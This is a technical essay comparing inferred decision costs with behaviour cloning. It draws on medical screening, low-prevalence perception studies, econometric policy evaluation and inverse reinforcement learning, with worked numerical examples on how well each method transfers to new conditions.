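Even if the analyst has inferred the right c and the doctor's values stay the same, c can change when the treatment improves. Suppose a new version of the drug causes 15 fewer units of harm to everyone who takes it, on the scale of the doctor's original cost matrix. The avoidable harm of a false alarm falls from 30 to 15. The avoidable harm of a miss rises from 270 to 285, because a missed patient now forgoes a better treatment. The new c is 15/300 = 0.05, so a miss is now 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

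At the clinic, the best cutoff falls from 0.59 to 0.22. Both methods stay at 0.59, because the clone copies that cutoff and the inferred c of 0.1 implies it. If a false alarm now counts as 1 and a miss as 19, both have an excess cost of 52 per 1,000. In the town, the base rate has changed as well. The inferred-cost method adjusts for the new base rate but still uses the old c, while the clone adjusts for neither change, so their excess costs are 16 and 118 per 1,000, respectively.

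The analyst can repair the inferred cost without new labels. The original labels showed that a false alarm was 1/9 as bad as a miss. If side effects account for all the harm of a false alarm and the new drug halves them, a false alarm now does half as much harm, and the harm of a miss rises by the same amount. The new odds are (1/2)/(9 + 1/2) = 1/19, which gives c = 0.05 again. Someone still has to notice the new drug and judge how much safer it is. The risk model needs no retraining if the analyst kept costs out of it, as Autor and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

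The analyst cannot give a clone this information directly. They could wait until the doctor has used the new drug for a while and train a new clone on her later labels, but mixing in her old labels would produce a cutoff between her old and new ones. If she takes months to trust the drug, her labels during that time will lag behind her values.

### How far people move their cutoffs

Laboratory experiments can test whether people adjust as the threshold rule requires, because the experimenter sets the base rates and the payoffs and knows which stimuli contain a signal.

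People move their criterion with the base rate. *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence* reports an average criterion of −0.03 after a cue that a signal was likely, 0.42 after an uninformative cue and 0.70 after a cue that it was unlikely. Participants' ability to tell signal from noise stayed the same. People also rely more on the base rate when the evidence is weak, as the theory predicts. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that the criterion moved further between blocks with base rates of 25% and 75% when the images were fainter.

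People often adjust too little when the base rate changes. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) asked observers to sort tilted ellipses into two categories. The probability of one category jumped among five values between 20% and 80% every 80 to 120 trials, and observers were told the right answer after each trial. One of the two best-fitting models was a running average of recent categories, pulled towards equal probabilities. The other was a Bayesian observer with incorrect beliefs about how the experiment worked. In both models, observers misjudge the base rate, an error that an analyst would mistake for a cost.

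A small pull towards equal probabilities matters most when a disease is rare. Suppose the doctor uses a weighted average of the true base rate and 50%, with 90% of the weight on the true rate. At the clinic she uses 23% instead of 20%, and the analyst infers c = 0.085, which is nearly right. In the town she uses 6.8% instead of 2%, and the analyst would infer c = 0.030 from her labels there. Her cutoff moves from 0.51 at the clinic to 1.21 in the town, where the correct cutoff for her costs is 1.85.

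An analyst who applied the 0.085 in the town would use a cutoff of 1.76, at a cost of 111, compared with 150 for the doctor's own decisions. Neither method reproduces her labels, but those based on the inferred cost differ from hers for 76 patients per 1,000, and the clone's differ for 193. When an expert adjusts only part of the way, her decisions in the target can therefore be poor evidence of her values, even if her labels at the source were good evidence.

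How people learn a base rate also seems to matter. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* describes many studies in which people underused base rates they read in a summary, and several in which they responded to base rates they learned through experience. So a memo telling the doctor that the disease is rare in the town may change her labels less than a few months of working there would.

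People may respond to costs less than to base rates. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people to judge which of two squares held more dots. In some trials a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and in others a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Someone who believed the cues and wanted the most points should have shifted towards the favoured side equally in both cases, but the participants shifted less for the points. An analyst who used one formula for both would infer different trade-offs from the same people, depending on whether the odds or the points differed between the sides.

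A more serious penalty for an error doesn't always make people avoid it. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a memory task in which one type of error had severe consequences and participants' memories gave them little or no useful evidence. The sensible policy was to give the safe answer nearly every time. Participants still made the critical error at average rates of at least 25%, even with feedback after each trial, and a personal financial penalty led to similar results. Costs inferred from their labels would have greatly understated how serious the error was. If doctors behave in the same way, an inferred c will be too close to 0.5, and a rule that applies it elsewhere will give too little weight to the worse error.

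### Missing rare cancers

The evidence closest to the doctor's move to the town comes from studies of searches for rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this research. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are similarly rare in airport screening and radiology. In North America, screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

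The best cutoff in the town misses a larger share of diseased patients than the best cutoff at the clinic, so a higher miss rate in the town is not necessarily a mistake. Experts make a mistake if they shift their cutoff too much or too little.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with practising radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast-imaging specialists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the specialists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could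 be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

Fitting two normal curves to these rates gives rough estimates of the implied costs. In the clinic, the readers called a case abnormal once the evidence favoured cancer by about 1.24 to 1. With prior odds of 1/99, that corresponds to a c of about 0.012, as if a miss were 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, they needed evidence of only 0.6 to 1, but the prior odds were even, so the implied c is 0.38, as if a miss were less than twice as bad. On a logarithmic scale, the readers changed the evidence they required between the two settings by only about a sixth as much as they would have with a fixed cost and correct beliefs.

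An analyst can't tell from these rates why c appears to change. Readers would have produced the same laboratory results if they kept the clinic's costs but still expected cancer in about 2% of cases, or if they knew the true share but cared less about misses because no patient's treatment depended on them. The inserted cancers may also have been easier or harder to spot than the usual ones, and the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner experiment was impossible because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

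The study does give a reason not to infer costs from a laboratory session and apply them in a clinic. With c = 0.38 and a prevalence of 1%, the rule would require evidence favoring cancer by about 60 to 1 before recalling a woman, and it would miss far more cancers than the radiologists did. The laboratory cutoff would predict the radiologists' labels in the clinic much more accurately.

Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence didn't change how well radiologists could separate abnormal images from normal ones. Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists could still have changed their cutoff, and that Gur's group later reported changes in the readers' confidence ratings that fit such a shift. Whether cutoff or skill changed matters to the analyst, because a new cutoff doesn't change the risk attached to each image, while a loss of skill would mean that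 the expert now sees less in the same image.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to detect targets didn't change reliably, and professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The true average may be smaller, since the smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Even a large shift by this measure may be smaller than the ideal one, because the measure compares the shift only with the variation between people.

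The shift was larger in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people shifted towards "absent" only with such feedback. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, removing the feedback reverses the effect, and people apply the rare label more freely. Screening doctors seldom learn at once whether they were right, so a doctor might keep her old cutoff in the town, and the clone would then predict her labels best. She might even lower her cutoff, and then both methods would fail to predict her labels. The threshold rule would still serve her values better than the clone if the analyst had inferred c correctly.

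Some misses come from inattention rather than from a cutoff. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other, and after a quarter of the searches the program asked participants whether their minds had been on the task. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and most of the analyses could explain the errors with little or no further effect of prevalence. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, partly because much earlier research points to one. The participants were members of the public doing a dull task online, so inattention could explain a quite different share of misses among radiologists.

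Inattention biases some estimates of c more than others. Suppose the doctor follows her cutoff of 0.59 but overlooks one patient in ten, whatever their score, and leaves them untreated. She then treats 36.5% of patients instead of 40.5%. An analyst who looked for the cutoff that would produce this treatment rate would infer c = 0.13. An analyst who instead looked for the risk at which she begins to treat most patients would still infer c = 0.1. A clone that outputs the most common label would also ignore her lapses, and both methods would do better than she does.

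### Skill, preference and mistaken risks among doctors

Doctors who see similar patients often make different decisions, and this can reflect differences in skill as well as in the costs they assign to errors. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays and whose patients reach them almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, whereas they would have missed less if radiologists differed only in how they weighed the errors. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also estimated that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, which makes it reasonable for the less skilled to diagnose pneumonia more readily.

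Suppose a colleague of the first doctor has the same c of 0.1 but reads the test less well, so that diseased and healthy patients look only 1 unit apart to her instead of 2. Her best policy is to treat 68% of patients, compared with 41% for the first doctor. She causes 498 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 221 and still misses 19 diseased patients instead of 16. An analyst who assumed that both doctors read the test equally well would infer a c of 0.02 from her treatment rate, as if she thought a miss was about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Applying that value elsewhere would lead to a lot of needless treatment. If she were better trained, her labels would change even though her values hadn't, so neither her clone nor the inferred 0.02 would predict her decisions afterwards.

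Mistaken beliefs about particular patients can be easier to detect than a mistaken base rate. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. The doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low, and left untested many whose risk was predictably high and who later suffered serious harm. Changing the threshold would have increased testing in both groups or reduced it in both, so no single c explains the pattern. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used later health outcomes to check whether the doctors knew something the algorithm didn't, and concluded that the doctors were misjudging risk, partly because they relied on too simple a picture of it.

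A clone of such doctors would reproduce both kinds of error. Combining an inferred c with good risk estimates could correct them, but the doctors' thresholds differ between kinds of patients, so the analyst would first have to choose which labels to infer c from. Averaging over all the labels gives a value that may not match any decision the doctors made.

In the published 2024 version of his test for judges, Rambachan found that at least 20% of those he studied in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. The test assumes that some characteristics affect the risk but not the costs. The formula for the mistaken doctor shows why this assumption helps. Suppose the labels imply c = 0.1 for patients with chest pain and c = 0.2 for those without, and the analyst assumes that the doctor's true c is the same for both groups. The cost odds are 1/9 and 1/4, so she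 must be underestimating the odds of disease in the second group, relative to the first, by a factor of 2.25.

The labels still don't show which group she judges correctly. Her c is 0.1 if it is the patients with chest pain and 0.2 if it is the others. She could also be wrong about both groups. A mistake that applies equally to every patient changes all the implied costs by the same factor, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

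## Testing an inferred cost and choosing between the two methods

Labels from one clinic can't show whether a doctor is applying her costs, a mistaken belief or a quota. Labels from several places or periods often can, because each explanation predicts a different response when conditions differ. An analyst who wants to use an inferred c in a new setting can work through four steps:

1. Estimate c separately for each site, period or range of base rates, and test whether the estimates agree.
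2. Leave out one setting, learn both rules from the others, and see which better predicts the expert's labels there.
3. Work out the target decisions for every value of c that fits the labels, and find the cases whose label depends on the value chosen.
4. Ask the expert to label some of those cases under the target's conditions.

### The same doctors at three hospitals

Suppose a group of doctors rotates among three hospitals that all use the clinic's test. The disease affects 2% of patients at a rural hospital (as in the town), 20% at a general hospital (as in the clinic) and 50% at a specialist hospital. At each hospital, the analyst finds the score at which the labels switch, then calculates the risk at that score. The table gives the results for three ways the doctors might decide.

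| How the doctors decide | Result | Rural, 2% | General, 20% | Specialist, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They apply c = 0.1 to the correct risks | Cutoff | 1.85 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| | Inferred c | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| They have c = 0.1 but believe 10% are diseased everywhere | Cutoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Inferred c | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| They treat the 5% with the highest scores | Cutoff | 1.76 | 2.72 | 3.28 |
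| | Inferred c | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The first pattern, in which the cutoff falls as the disease becomes more common but the risk at the cutoff stays the same, supports a shared cost. Doctors with the fixed belief use the same cutoff at every hospital, so the inferred c rises with the base rate. Under the quota, the cutoff rises with the base rate because more sick patients compete for each place. The analyst can confirm a quota by checking the share of patients treated, which is 5% at every hospital under the quota but would be 4%, 41% and 76% under a shared cost. With data from the rural hospital alone, the quota and the shared cost look almost the same.

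Doctors who only partly adjust to the true base rate produce a milder version of the second pattern. If they put 90% of the weight on the true base rate and the rest on 50%, as in an earlier example, the three estimates are 0.03, 0.085 and 0.10.

The analyst has to estimate the risks separately at each hospital, because using the general hospital's risk formula everywhere would reverse the conclusion. Doctors with a shared cost would seem to have c values of 0.58, 0.10 and 0.03 at the three hospitals, while those with the fixed belief would seem to have 0.2 at all three.

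If the labels contain no mistakes, the labels from each hospital limit c to an interval, and one cost can explain all the labels only if the intervals overlap. Intervals of 0.07 to 0.14, 0.084 to 0.121 and 0.06 to 0.11 share the range 0.084 to 0.11, which is narrower than any of the three. If the labels are noisy, the analyst can fit one model with a single threshold and another with a threshold for each hospital, then test whether the second improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

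Small samples can hide a real difference. For all three estimates to fall within 0.02 of c with 95% probability, the formula for the number of decisions gives about 650 at the rural hospital, 160 at the general hospital and 210 at the specialist hospital. The rural hospital needs the most because few of its patients have risks near 0.1. With this many decisions, two estimates more than 0.04 apart would be good evidence against a single cost.

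Laidlaw and Russell proposed a fairness test that makes the same comparison between groups such as insured and uninsured patients. The calculation works for any attribute, so the analyst can compare hospitals or years instead. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if c is the same in every group, the decisions satisfy group calibration. This means that the decision-maker applies one threshold to a score, and that patients with the same score have the same chance of disease whatever their group. If c differs between two groups and some patients have risks between the two values, the decisions don't satisfy group calibration.

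Comparing thresholds is safer than comparing outcomes, which can differ between hospitals even when the doctors use the same threshold. When the doctors share c = 0.1, 26% of the patients they treat at the rural hospital have the disease, compared with 45% at the general hospital and 65% at the specialist hospital. These rates are averages over everyone treated, including patients far above the threshold, and the specialist hospital has many more of those. Someone who looked only at the rates might wrongly conclude that the doctors treat too readily at the rural hospital. Researchers on fairness call this the problem of infra-marginality.

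Unequal estimates need more interpretation here than in a fairness audit. They may reflect different values, a quota, a wrong belief, or a risk model that performs worse at one hospital. Following the same doctors across hospitals is more informative than comparing different doctors, whose values may differ.

Equal estimates don't prove that the inferred cost is right, because doctors who misjudged the odds of disease by the same factor at every hospital would also produce equal estimates.

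Economists have a general version of this test for people who choose under changing prices. Suppose that in one week bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a shopper spends 10 on two loaves and four cheeses. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 on four loaves and two cheeses. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 8. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

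*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* presents Afriat's theorem, which shows that a single utility function can explain a finite record of such choices if and only if the record contains no contradiction of this kind, including longer cycles. The method gives a set of possible utility functions instead of a best guess. To predict a choice at new prices, the analyst lists every choice that would not contradict the record. An interval for c can serve the same purpose.

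### Predicting labels at a hospital left out

Agreement between estimates is indirect evidence that a rule will transfer. A more direct test is to learn both rules at one hospital and use them to predict labels at another. The analyst should test on the hospital that most resembles the target. If the disease is rare at the target, the analyst should learn the rules at the general hospital and test them at the rural one. The table gives the number of wrong predictions per 1,000 rural patients.

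| How the doctors decide | Inferred cost | Clone | Predicting "no" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost | 0 | 246 | 43 |
| Fixed belief | 152 | 0 | 172 |
| Quota of 5% | 49 | 42 | 50 |

The inferred-cost method predicts every label if the doctors share a cost, and the clone does so if they have a fixed belief. Under the quota, the doctors treat only 50 patients per 1,000, so predicting "no" for everyone would be 95% accurate. Both methods are more accurate than that, but the clone finds only 8 of the 50 treated patients.

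The clone predicts better under the fixed belief only because it repeats the doctors' mistake. When a prediction is poor, an analyst who wants to serve the doctors' values should therefore find out why the labels differ from it.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a large test of this kind in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They compared how well two economic models of attitudes to risk and two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, predict the certain sum of money that people consider as good as a given lottery. Each sample came from a different group of people. They trained every method on some groups, tested it on others, and pooled the errors over many ways of dividing the groups.

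The flexible algorithms were slightly better for most groups when the training and test data came from the same group, but the economic models were more reliable when the data came from different groups. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the test group itself. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model in which people can distort probabilities, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst failures were much larger than those of the economic model.

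The difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same lotteries. The flexible algorithms therefore had more trouble with new lotteries than with new people. A new lottery is like a hypothermic patient to a clone that has never seen one. The economic models had little advantage when people's responses to the same lotteries changed, which would correspond to doctors whose costs differ.

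They propose a second ratio to help decide whether to collect more data. It divides a method's error in the new setting by the error the same method would have if fitted there. A ratio near 1 means that new labels would add little, and a high ratio means that retraining is worthwhile. Their intervals assume that the new setting comes from the same population of settings as the old ones, though they also give a version that relaxes this assumption. Three hospitals are too few for a reliable interval, and a target that is unusual in some new way may not resemble any of them.

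### The whole range of c and the cases worth asking about

The ten files from the clinic put c between 0.084 and 0.121. The analyst can apply both ends of this range to the target instead of choosing one value. At the rural hospital, the cutoff would be 1.75 with the lowest value and 1.95 with the highest. Whichever value is right, patients who score below 1.75 remain untreated and those who score at least 1.95 get treatment, so the uncertainty about c can affect only the 16 patients per 1,000 who score in between.

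A wider range for c leaves more treatment decisions uncertain. From the clinic's total numbers of treated and untreated patients, the analyst could infer only that c was between 0.027 and 0.454. The rural cutoff could then be anywhere from 1.15 to 2.85, and 13% of patients would fall between those scores, including 60% of the diseased ones. The analyst would still know whether to treat the other 87%.

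The same calculation shows which patients to ask the doctors about. The clone and the inferred-cost rule disagree on the 246 rural patients per 1,000 who score between 0.59 and 1.85. A doctor's label for a patient outside that range can't distinguish the two rules. If she leaves a patient who scores 1.6 untreated (a risk of 0.063 at the rural hospital) and treats one who scores 2.0 (a risk of 0.131), her labels fit the inferred range for c and contradict the clone. Further cases chosen by bisection could then narrow that range.

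If she treats a patient who scores 1.2, she may have a c below 0.03 or may not have adjusted to the lower base rate. The analyst can separate these explanations by asking her to label the same files twice, first with only the score and then with each patient's risk beside it. If her labels switch at a score of 1.00 the first time and 1.85 the second, her c is 0.1 and she had the wrong base rate in mind. If they switch at 1.00 both times, she either has a low c or ignores the stated risk. The test is imperfect because people may respond differently to a printed probability than to one they learned from experience.

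### Testing a rule that is already in use

Often a hospital already has a rule and wants to know whether conditions have changed enough to replace it. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test for this called RADAR. It applies to any decision that someone chose to minimise an expected cost whose form is known but whose trade-offs are not. The hospital's cutoff of 0.59 is such a decision. The test has three steps:

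1. Use data from the original conditions to find the trade-off under which the existing decision comes closest to being optimal.
2. Divide the new data in two at random. With the first part, find the best decision for that trade-off under the new conditions.
3. With the second part, measure how much more the existing decision costs than the new one, and test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand.

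Choosing the new decision on one set of data and evaluating it on another prevents it from looking good just because it fits the noise. The quantity in step 3 estimates the excess cost of the existing rule. If the rural hospital used the general hospital's cutoff, the excess cost would be 174 per 1,000 patients when a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, far above any reasonable tolerance. If the general hospital simply received more high-scoring referrals, the excess cost would be zero, and the test should not lead to a new cutoff even though both the mix of scores and the share of diseased patients had changed.

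Ordinary tests for a change in the data don't distinguish changes that affect the best decision from changes that don't. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu simulated a shop that divides its capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of items representing demand. When they changed the kinds of clothing but not the share of each group, the best allocation stayed the same. For a large change of this kind, RADAR raised a false alarm in 6% of 50 trials, close to the intended 5%, while a test for any change in the pictures raised one in every trial. They then changed the shares in a way that made the allocation worse without much affecting its total cost. RADAR detected the largest of these changes in 68% of trials, while a monitor that tracked the cost of the allocation detected it in 4%.

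RADAR was also applied to the plan that divided Atlanta's 78 police beats into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. The planners' trade-off between response times and workload was unknown, so RADAR inferred it from the plan. It first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a standard test for changing data had raised one at every check from the start. The 2019 replacement plan reduced workload imbalance by 43%, which is some evidence that the old plan had become inadequate. This doesn't show that June 2016 was the right date for the alarm, and the test covered only one city.

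RADAR needs the correct form of the cost, an original decision that was close to optimal, and data from the target. For the hospital, those data must include outcomes or reliable risk estimates, since scores alone don't determine a cutoff's cost. A hospital with a quota would fail the first requirement, and doctors who assumed a wrong base rate would fail the second, so RADAR can't replace the comparison between hospitals.

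RADAR may also fail to reach a verdict when several trade-offs explain the original decision. With the earlier test that reports only whether the score is above 1, treating everyone with a positive result at the general hospital fits any c from 0.045 to 0.570. At the rural hospital, a positive result means a risk of 0.098, so the rule is still the best one if c is below that. If c is 0.570, the best policy is to treat nobody, and the rule has an excess cost of 81 per 1,000 on the scale where the two error costs sum to 1. With a tolerance of 10, the rule is therefore acceptable at some of these values of c but not others. Zheng and colleagues call such cases indeterminate and point out that more data from the target can't resolve them; only better evidence about the trade-off can.

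### Structural and reduced-form models in economics

Economists have argued about a similar choice since the 1940s. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The "meteorological" and the "engineering" type of econometric inference*, describes letters that Jakob Marschak and Trygve Haavelmo exchanged in 1943. The title contrasts forecasting the weather, which the forecaster doesn't influence, with predicting how a machine will behave after someone alters it.

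The Cowles economists developed the distinction between structural and reduced-form models, as Heckman (1999) recounts in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. A structural equation describes how one group behaves, such as how much buyers want at each price. A reduced form relates an outcome, such as the quantity sold, directly to outside conditions, such as the weather and the tax rate, and so combines the behaviour of buyers and sellers. Here, c is a structural quantity, while a clone is a reduced form because its cutoff combines the doctor's costs with the base rate and the accuracy of the test.

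Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models governments then used to compare policies were of little use for that purpose. People choose their decision rules to suit their circumstances. A new policy changes those circumstances, so the rules change too, and a model fitted to the old rules gives wrong answers. For example, households base their spending largely on the income they expect over the long run. If the government announces a temporary tax, they spend much as before, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps. A model that took this share as fixed would predict their spending wrongly. Lucas credited earlier economists, including Marschak in a 1953 essay, with anticipating most of his criticism.

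He accepted that the same models forecast well in the short run, but denied that this showed they could evaluate a new policy. Similarly, matching 99.9% of the doctor's labels at the clinic doesn't show that a clone will match them when conditions change. Forecasters kept their models accurate partly by adjusting them to recent errors, much as an analyst might retrain a clone every month. Retraining works while conditions change slowly, but the clone will be wrong for a time after a sudden change.

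Lucas added a condition that also limits the inferred-cost method. Outsiders can predict how people will respond to a change only if both groups have the same view of what has changed. The analyst can calculate the doctor's new cutoff from c and the rural base rate, but the doctor will use that cutoff only if she also knows the base rate.

Critics reply that structural models rest on assumptions that often turn out to be wrong. Heckman, who is sympathetic to the approach, calls its empirical record "at best, mixed" and writes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters. Some critics turned to statistical models that assume less and follow the data more closely; the counterpart here is a regularly retrained clone. Others looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance changes one condition; here, doctors who rotate among hospitals could provide one.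 Others tested how much their results depended on the assumptions, which here means calculating decisions over the whole range of c.

Both sides can be right, because a quantity may be stable under one change and not another. Heckman defines invariance relative to a particular outside variable. The doctor's c may stay the same when the base rate changes but fall when a safer drug arrives. The analyst therefore needs only a cost that stays the same under the expected change. The three-hospital comparison tests this for changes in the base rate, but not for the arrival of a new drug.

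### Which method to use

The final table assumes that the analyst wants to serve the expert's values. "Infer" means applying c to the target's risks. "Combine" means letting the expert examine the patient, using her label as further evidence about the risk, and then applying c. "Outcomes" means records of the true class.

| What changes | Outcomes | Information missing from the file | Evidence about c | Better choice |
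|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Not needed | Little | Not needed | Copy |
| Base rate | Available in the source, with scores from the target | Little | Estimates agree across settings | Infer |
| Base rate | Available in the source | Little | Estimates rise with the base rate while the cutoff stays the same | Ask again, showing each patient's risk |
| Base rate | Available in the source | Little | Doctors treat the same share everywhere | Ask about the limit on places, then treat the patients with the highest risks |
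| Case mix, with all kinds of case common in the source | Not needed | Little | Not needed | Copy |
| Case mix, with new kinds of case | Available for the new cases | Little | Estimates agree across settings | Infer |
| Case mix, with new kinds of case | Unavailable for the new cases | Little | Any | Ask again, about a sample of the new cases |
| A test arrives or disappears | Enough to estimate the new risks | Little | Estimates agree across settings | Infer |
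| Base rate or case mix | Available for treated and untreated patients | Signs that the expert sees in person | Estimates agree after allowing for the signs | Combine |
| Base rate or case mix | Available only for treated patients | Signs that the expert sees in person | Uncertain | Ask again, and follow up some untreated patients |
| Harm done by the treatment | Available in the source | Little | c changes by a known amount | Infer, with the adjusted c |
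| Harm done by the treatment | Any | Any | c changes by an unknown amount | Ask again |
| Any, for labels with no independent truth | None exist | Any | c has no clear meaning | Copy, and check with new labels from the target |

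## The parallel with reward learning and behaviour cloning in AI

People who train robots and language models face a similar choice. Given a record of what an expert did, they can copy it or try to work out what the expert was aiming for. Reinforcement learning describes such tasks as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state and an agent takes an action, which earns a reward and may affect the next state. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

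Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions, just as the clone reproduces the doctor's labels. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain those actions. An agent can then look for the best policy under that reward, in the original environment or a new one.

### The doctor's task as a decision process

Laidlaw and Russell show in an appendix that inverse decision theory is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. The doctor's task has two states, healthy and diseased, and two actions, leaving and treating. It is "partially observed" because she never sees the state itself. Each patient is one step:

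1. The process draws a state. At the clinic this is "diseased" with probability 0.2, whatever the last patient had and whatever the doctor did about it.
2. The doctor sees a score, which comes from the distribution for that state.
3. She acts and earns a reward of −c for a false alarm, −(1 − c) for a miss and 0 for a correct decision.

Her best action depends on the risk q(x), which is her belief about the state. The discount doesn't matter because her actions don't affect later patients.

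| Screening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| True class, Y | State |
| Label, Ŷ | Action |
| Cost of an error | Reward, with the sign reversed |
| Score, x | Observation |
| Risk, q(x) | Belief about the state |
| Base rate | Dynamics |
| Scores of healthy and diseased patients | Observation probabilities |
| Clone | Policy learned by behaviour cloning |
| Inverse decision theory | Inverse reinforcement learning |

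The move to the town therefore changes the dynamics, and a new test changes the observation probabilities. A change in case mix usually alters both without changing the belief at each score.

### When a reward transfers better than a policy

In an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated the reward as a more transferable description of a task than the policy. The screening results support this claim only in some conditions. The inferred cost did far better than the clone when the base rate fell. But a good clone did just as well when only the case mix changed, and it did better than the inferred cost when the doctor's mistaken belief about the clinic's base rate happened to match the town's base rate.

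Using the inferred cost also required knowing the town's risks. Similarly, a robot can't work out how to move in a new environment from a reward alone. It must also know the new dynamics or learn them by trial and error, and a comparison with a copied policy should account for that extra information.

### Rewards that absorb the source's dynamics

The doctor's costs have a property that most rewards lack: all cost matrices with the same c rank all possible rules in the same order, whatever the distribution of patients. An analyst who recovers c therefore needs to know nothing more about the costs to choose between rules at the clinic or in the town.

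In tasks with many steps, two rewards can agree on the best policy in the source and disagree elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to "reward shaping". Let r be the true reward, γ the discount factor and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaped reward is

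r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This reward has the same best policy as r because the added terms cancel along any path, except for a part that depends on the starting state. An observer who sees only the best policy can't tell which of these rewards produced it.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital reaches a junction where a left turn leads to the pharmacy and a right turn leads to a cupboard. The trip ends after either turn. The true reward is 1 for being at the pharmacy and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the pharmacy is worth 1, the cupboard 0 and the junction 0.9. Using these values as Φ gives the following rewards.

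| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Be at the pharmacy | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Be at the cupboard | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Only a penalty for turning right remains. If the learning program attaches that penalty to the action and the hospital later swaps the two rooms, a robot that maximises the shaped reward will turn left and deliver to the cupboard. If the program instead attaches the penalty to arriving at the cupboard, the reward will still work after the swap. Both versions fit equally well in the source because turning right always led to the cupboard there.

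The penalty on right turns is the sequential version of the loss that only encodes the doctor's labels. Fu and colleagues found several cases in which, after the environment changed, a learned reward of this kind only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert.

Their remedy is to let the learned reward depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the source's dynamics link every state to every other, the learned reward has the same best policy as the true one under all dynamics. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The theorem assumes an expert who chooses better actions more often but not always, so that we can infer how the expert values each action from how often they choose it. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state to work under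 all dynamics.

This remedy would not work for the doctor, because her actions don't affect which state comes next. A reward that ignored her actions would make every rule equally good. Her costs have to depend on both the label and the true class, and they transfer because they depend on nothing else. In both settings the analyst makes transfer possible by restricting what the reward may depend on, but the right restriction varies with the task.

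*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the linking condition with one on the matrix of transition probabilities, P. As the discount factor approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where I is the identity matrix. A building with two wings and no passage between them fails this condition. Adding 5 to the reward of every state in one wing changes nobody's behaviour while the wings are separate, so a learner cannot rule out the bonus from any record of behaviour. If the owner later opens a door between the wings, an agent whose reward includes the bonus may cross over for no good reason.

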